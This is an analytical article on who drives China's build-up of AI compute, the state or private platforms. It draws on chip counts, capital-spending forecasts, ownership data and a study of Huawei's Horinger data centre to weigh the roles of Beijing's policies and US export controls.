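Much of the private sector's compute, including its stockpile of Nvidia chips, came through routes that governments have since closed or narrowed. An H20 chip bought in 2025 can serve users for years, but demand keeps growing, so a fixed stock meets a shrinking share of it. When the AI company MiniMax released its M4 model in December 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, scored the model 50 out of 100 and blamed a shortage of compute.

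The platforms hope efficiency will make up part of the difference. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, says computing efficiency in training and inference doubles every year, so the same data centre can do more work. Tencent also says Chinese chips can already handle its inference, which would free more of its Nvidia chips for training.

The November rule on renting is a bigger problem, because data centres abroad gave Chinese firms access to the newest Nvidia chips, which are the most useful for training. Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that Tencent's next model may take longer to train. Alibaba may lower its goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. It expects its cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% next year, down from 53% in the latest quarter. Switching inference to Chinese chips does little to help with training, where Lau says Chinese suppliers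 will eventually catch up.

Beijing has also restricted the platforms, both by warning them against the H20 and H200 and through pressure that affects their budgets. Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that in May ByteDance was raising its planned capital spending for 2026 by at least that much and giving a larger share to Chinese chips, partly to reduce its geopolitical risk and partly to heed Beijing's call. Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese companies traditionally spent 50% to 75% of their capital budgets on foreign chips, so even a modest shift moves billions of dollars to Chinese suppliers at no cost to the state.

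But Beijing's pressure mainly affects which chips the platforms buy. ByteDance raised its total budget at the same time, and rising demand for AI is enough to explain the increase. The platforms also have their own reasons to buy Chinese chips, since Washington can cut off the American ones at short notice. A budget that favours Huawei could reflect pressure from either government, and the spending figures don't show which.

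The hardest objection to answer is that Chinese chips come from factories the state helped to build. US controls stop TSMC from making advanced chips for companies in mainland China, so Alibaba, like Huawei, needs Chinese factories to make its designs. SMIC reportedly gives Huawei priority, so Alibaba may not get enough chips even with a good design and plenty of money.

Supporters of the private case can answer that factories need customers, and that the platforms now help pay for the factories' growth. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the memory maker CXMT, according to Cunningham, and Tencent also has a long-term deal with CXMT. ByteDance's agreement is worth more than four times the Big Fund's $1.5 billion investment in SMIC. But CXMT already had memory to sell when ByteDance signed, after years of support from the Big Fund and the city of Hefei. The platforms can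 help fund such a factory's expansion, but there is little sign that they would have paid to build it.

Alibaba's plans depend on these factories. Wu expects the company's investment to peak between 2027 and mid-2028, as the supply of T-Head chips grows, and its cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. If the factories deliver late, Alibaba will be unable to get the chips even though it has the money for them.

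## Where the analysts part, and what the figures show

Some analysts accept parts of both cases. Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Full Stack*, a paper for the think tank RAND, credit private technology firms with most of the growth in Chinese AI, and the state with making those firms more competitive through talent, research and subsidised compute. They also find waste, such as poor allocation of AI chips among companies. Their "growth" covers better models and wider use of AI, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether the state or private firms are mainly behind the chips.

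RAND's *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* addresses that question more directly. It says Beijing prefers state-owned companies for the early stages of supply chains and for security-sensitive work, and steers private firms with tools such as regulation, a Communist Party presence inside companies and small state shareholdings. Cheng (2025) adds that local governments often pay AI firms to follow central policy, whereas outsiders tend to expect them to give orders. A private firm's purchase can therefore be partly a state decision, though a firm can turn down a subsidy more easily than an order.

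The most detailed evidence of mixed state and private ownership comes from WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), which examines five leading Chinese AI start-ups. The Beijing company of Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, has thirteen direct shareholders, none of which is a government body. WireScreen then looked at who had invested in those shareholders, and in the investors behind them. If a city owns a quarter of a fund that holds 12% of Moonshot, for example, this method assigns 3% of Moonshot to the city. In total, it assigns 18.1% of Moonshot to eighteen government bodies. WireScreen concludes that "private or state-owned?" is the wrong question.

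The state's 18.1% share of Moonshot is weak evidence that it directs the company. The national pension fund accounts for 7.4 points of that, and the rest belongs to bodies such as Shenzhen's finance bureau and the city government of Yangzhou, which have no obvious common plan. Investors in a fund don't usually choose which companies it backs, and Moonshot's founder holds 51.8%. The state's share of DeepSeek is only 0.28%, held through a national AI fund. It is reportedly the only outside stake with a vote, but the founder has 81.6% and can outvote it. WireScreen warns that ownership is different from control, and its figures leave out most shares held through offshore holding companies.

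WireScreen is right that "private" and "state-owned" are poor labels for these companies, but its own figures show that the mix of state and private ownership can be measured. A pension fund's stake in Moonshot is very different from a ministry ordering chips. The same approach works for compute if one traces the money and the chips instead of relying on labels.

### Who pays

Two forecasts, both reported by the South China Morning Post, differ on whether the government or internet companies would provide most of China's AI capital spending. In June 2025, Bank of America expected spending of 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to $98 billion) that year, with up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) from the government and up to 172 billion ($24 billion) from the big internet companies, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). At 400 billion yuan, the government's share would be 57% to 67%. The other forecast,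 for 2026, put internet platforms' spending at $83 billion out of $105 billion, or 79%.

Much of the difference comes from what each total includes. Bank of America's total includes public money. The bank's analyst Matty Zhao said that a larger share of spending would go on data centre construction and energy infrastructure in China than in the US. The $105 billion is what Chinese cloud providers were expected to spend, according to GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan*. That total leaves out government budgets, so it isn't evidence that the government pays little.

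The two forecasts also differ on the platforms' own spending. The $83 billion was forecast as a 38% rise, which implies about $60 billion in 2025, two and a half times Bank of America's $24 billion. *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* (Liu, 2025) reports a December 2025 UBS estimate that supports the higher figure, putting the year's capital spending by leading internet companies at about 400 billion yuan ($56.6 billion).

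UBS counted all capital spending and Bank of America counted only the part for AI, but this probably explains only some of the gap. Alibaba's three-year plan averaged 127 billion yuan a year, which would have left 45 billion of Bank of America's 172 billion for ByteDance, Tencent and everyone else. Tencent had spent 36.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 alone, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *China’s AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025). Researchers at Renmin University expected the tech giants and the three state telecom operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). Bank of America's forecast leaves at most 300 billion for those companies if the government spends its full 400 billion.

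Newer estimates for 2026 are higher than the $105 billion. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing*, published in September, projects 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), about double the 2025 figure, with ByteDance adding the most. Moody's expects $140 to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, up from about $65 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026).

| Forecaster | Year | Total | Whose spending |
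|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 2025 | 600–700 billion yuan | Government, internet companies, telecom operators |
| Renmin University | 2025 | 490 billion yuan | Tech giants and state telecom operators |
| UBS | 2025 | About 400 billion yuan | Leading internet companies |
| Rhodium Group | 2026 | 932 billion yuan | Platforms, Huawei, state telecom operators, AI labs, data centre firms |
| Moody's | 2026 and 2027 | $140–165 billion a year | Leading technology companies |

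Bank of America's split can be roughly corrected by replacing its 172 billion yuan for internet companies with UBS's 400 billion. This raises the total to between 828 and 928 billion yuan and lowers the government's share to between 43% and 48%. The remaining 28 to 128 billion was to come from telecom operators and special-purpose bonds, which local governments issue. If that also counts as state money, the state's share is 52% to 57% on the corrected figures and 71% to 75% on the original ones. The state side may therefore have paid for between half and three quarters of the build-up in 2025. All of these shares depend on the 400 billion yuan of government spending, a forecast maximum that Bank of America's published summary does not break down.

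The state's share has probably fallen since. The draft state plan described earlier also comes to 400 billion yuan a year, so government spending may be roughly flat while company spending has doubled. Adding that 400 billion to Rhodium's 932 billion would put the government's share at 30%. But Rhodium's total includes the state telecom operators, which would run most of the centres in the plan, so this calculation may count some money twice, and it treats some state companies' spending as company rather than government spending.

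It is also hard to say where a company's money originally came from. Rhodium Group finds that Chinese AI firms rely heavily on bank loans and share sales, and the state dominates China's banking system. But a state bank's loan to a private firm such as Alibaba is not a subsidy if it carries a normal interest rate, and Alibaba decides how to spend it. The state-owned telecom operators earn much of their money from phone customers but decide for themselves how to spend it. It would therefore make little sense to count the loan as state money and the phone revenue as private.

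### Whose chips

Counting chips avoids some of these accounting problems. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chips provide 904,000 of about 2.84 million H100-equivalents, or 32%. The rest comes from foreign chips, with 36% of the total rented abroad, 16% imported legally and 16% smuggled. Chinese chips provide almost exactly half of the capacity located inside China.

The 32% share is very uncertain. If the true number of Chinese chips were at the bottom of ChinaTalk's range and every other route were at the top of its own, the share would be 13%. With the extremes reversed, it would be 48%. Neither is likely, because every error would have to push the share in the same direction.

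The Chinese share is also rising. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) report that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. This is 257,000 more than ChinaTalk counted. The extra chips would add about 195,000 H100-equivalents and bring the share to 36% if nothing else had changed.

Private companies buy Chinese chips too, so the split between Chinese and foreign chips is not a split between state and private buyers. Meituan and DeepSeek, both private, have large numbers of Chinese chips in use or on order. About 11% of the Chinese-made compute comes from chips that Alibaba and Baidu designed. Huawei's 78% is hard to classify as state or private, because its employees own the company but SMIC, which makes its newer chips, has received state money.

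State buyers evidently used foreign chips, since Beijing ordered state-funded data centres in November 2025 to stop buying and using them. Most of the rented compute serves private firms, but they rent so much of it abroad because two governments restrict what they can install at home.

ChinaTalk's sources mostly don't show who bought each batch of chips, so the total can't be split between state and private buyers. The 32% is a good measure of how far China still depends on foreign chips, but it is almost no help in judging whether the state or the private sector is in charge.

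### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, mixes the categories at a single site. It lies in one of the hubs of East Data West Computing. Cottier and Bye estimated its capacity mainly from satellite images of the cooling equipment. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much computing power the building can hold.

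The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because it has too few cooling towers for AI servers. In the other two they found four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. In some images, coloured "ghosts" around the cooling fans showed that the fans were turning, and there seemed to be water vapour above a tower at one building. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with a combined 170 megawatts, and the fourth was due to follow in December.

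Satellite images don't show the chips inside, so Cottier and Bye looked at which chips Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 3% of ChinaTalk's total for all of China and 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

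Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, and the site has cost about $6.4 billion so far, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The project therefore looks company-funded, although there is no public figure for any help with land, taxes or electricity. The users are harder to identify because the campus probably serves many customers.

The government and Huawei shared the decisions. The government chose the area as a hub, and land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony. Satellite images show that villages were removed to make room. Huawei designed the chips and decided to put about a ninth of all the 910Cs it had sold into this site.

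Analysts took apart a 910C and found Taiwanese silicon and South Korean memory. If the 910Cs at Horinger are similar, chipmaking backed by the state's Big Fund had little to do with much of the compute running there now. The fund's role should grow with the next building, which Epoch AI expects to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950 chips. These rely much more on SMIC.

Forecasters classify spending on such a site differently. Rhodium Group puts Huawei in one group with the three state telecom operators, so counting that whole group as "the state" would remove the billions for Horinger from the private total. The published summary of Bank of America's forecast names no category that clearly fits Huawei. The most accurate description is probably that a company paid for the data centre in a place the government had picked, but no spending table has a category for that arrangement.

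Epoch AI searched the main hubs and found only two other data centres likely to match Horinger. One is another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, and the other belongs to VNET, which Rhodium lists as an independent operator. The state telecom operators may have more compute in total, spread over many smaller centres, but they own none of the three largest sites Epoch AI identified.

### What firms would buy if they could choose

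Whether the state drives purchases of Chinese chips depends on what firms would have bought otherwise. Sales of Ascend chips don't show this, because the memory shortage that Epoch AI describes limits Huawei's output. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, its sales will be the same whether customers prefer its chips or have no alternative.

It is more useful to compare periods in which the two governments had different rules.

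| Period | Washington | Beijing | What Chinese firms did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | Allowed the A100 | No known restriction | Bought about 198,000 A100s |
| April–July 2025 | Stopped H20 sales | No known restriction | Lost their main legal source of Nvidia chips |
| Early 2026 to mid-May | Cleared ten firms to buy H200s | Told firms not to buy | Bought no H200s |
| August–October 2026 | Allowed limited sales | Allowed some imports | Bought most of $2.4 billion of Nvidia chips |

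The early period shows that firms wanted Nvidia chips when neither government interfered. But Chinese chips have improved since then, so this is poor evidence of what firms would choose today.

In early 2026 Beijing was mainly responsible for keeping the H200 out, since Washington had cleared some buyers. Firms bought the chip once Beijing relented, so Beijing's rules made a real difference, at least for this chip in those months. The spring of 2025 could in principle isolate Washington's effect, but three months was too short for firms to redesign data centres around another chip. But Rhodium Group reports that Tencent's capital spending trended lower in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. If Ascend chips had been plentiful and nearly as good, Tencent could have spent the money on those.

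Chinese firms came closest to a free choice of chips in data centres abroad, where Beijing's rules for state-funded centres didn't apply and Washington let them rent Nvidia chips from foreign owners until November 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that they rented about a million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips, many of them the newest models. This is imperfect evidence that they preferred Nvidia, because Huawei had few chips to spare for export.

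Going by Cunningham's comparison of Nvidia and Ascend chips, a buyer paying $20,000 per Ascend would spend $60,000 to $100,000 to replace one Nvidia GB300 for inference, and $160,000 to $200,000 for training, before the extra electricity and networking. Huawei could cut its prices in an open market, and would probably have to. It might then win a good deal of inference work, but training work would be much harder to win. Epoch AI also expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for training for at least the next few years, largely because the software for Chinese chips has more bugs and worse documentation.

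Without the restrictions, there might also have been fewer Ascend chips to buy. SemiAnalysis wrote that SMIC gave a fairly small share of its capacity to Ascend chips because phone processors, which are smaller and easier to make, were better business. The government has reportedly decided to put Huawei first in SMIC's AI chip production despite that commercial incentive. Beijing may therefore have affected the supply of Chinese chips more than demand, since US bans alone gave firms a strong reason to want them.

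US export rules clearly reduce China's total compute and raise the Chinese-made share. CFR calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Adding those chips, which never arrived, would more than double ChinaTalk's total and cut the Chinese-made share from 32% to about 15%, though Chinese firms might not have wanted or been able to afford that many.

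Ending the controls now would not restore the 2022 market. Firms have seen Washington ban a chip, allow it and restrict it again, so a sensible buyer would keep some Ascend chips as insurance. DeepSeek is also planning for the long term, with a site in Inner Mongolia that TechNode says may eventually draw about a gigawatt, several times what Horinger uses now. What firms would buy "without US bans" therefore depends on what the phrase means. They would probably have bought few Ascend chips if the bans had never happened, but might still buy quite a lot if the bans ended tomorrow.

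Better data could separate these effects. Monthly chip orders would show whether state-funded data centres, which the November 2025 ban covered, turned to Ascend chips faster than private ones. The ban did not cover private buyers, but Beijing had warned them against buying the H20 and later the H200. If both groups switched at the same rate, the ban itself probably added little to those warnings and the US rules. Prices would also help. If firms pay a large premium for smuggled Nvidia chips when they could get Ascends at the list price, they are buying Ascends mainly because better chips are hard to get.

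The US rule on renting will provide a clearer test in mid-February 2027, when the 90-day period for existing data centres ends. If Chinese firms then lose rented chips while Beijing's rules stay the same, the US rule will be the most likely cause of any jump in demand for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei may have no more chips to sell by then, so prices and waiting times could rise before sales do.
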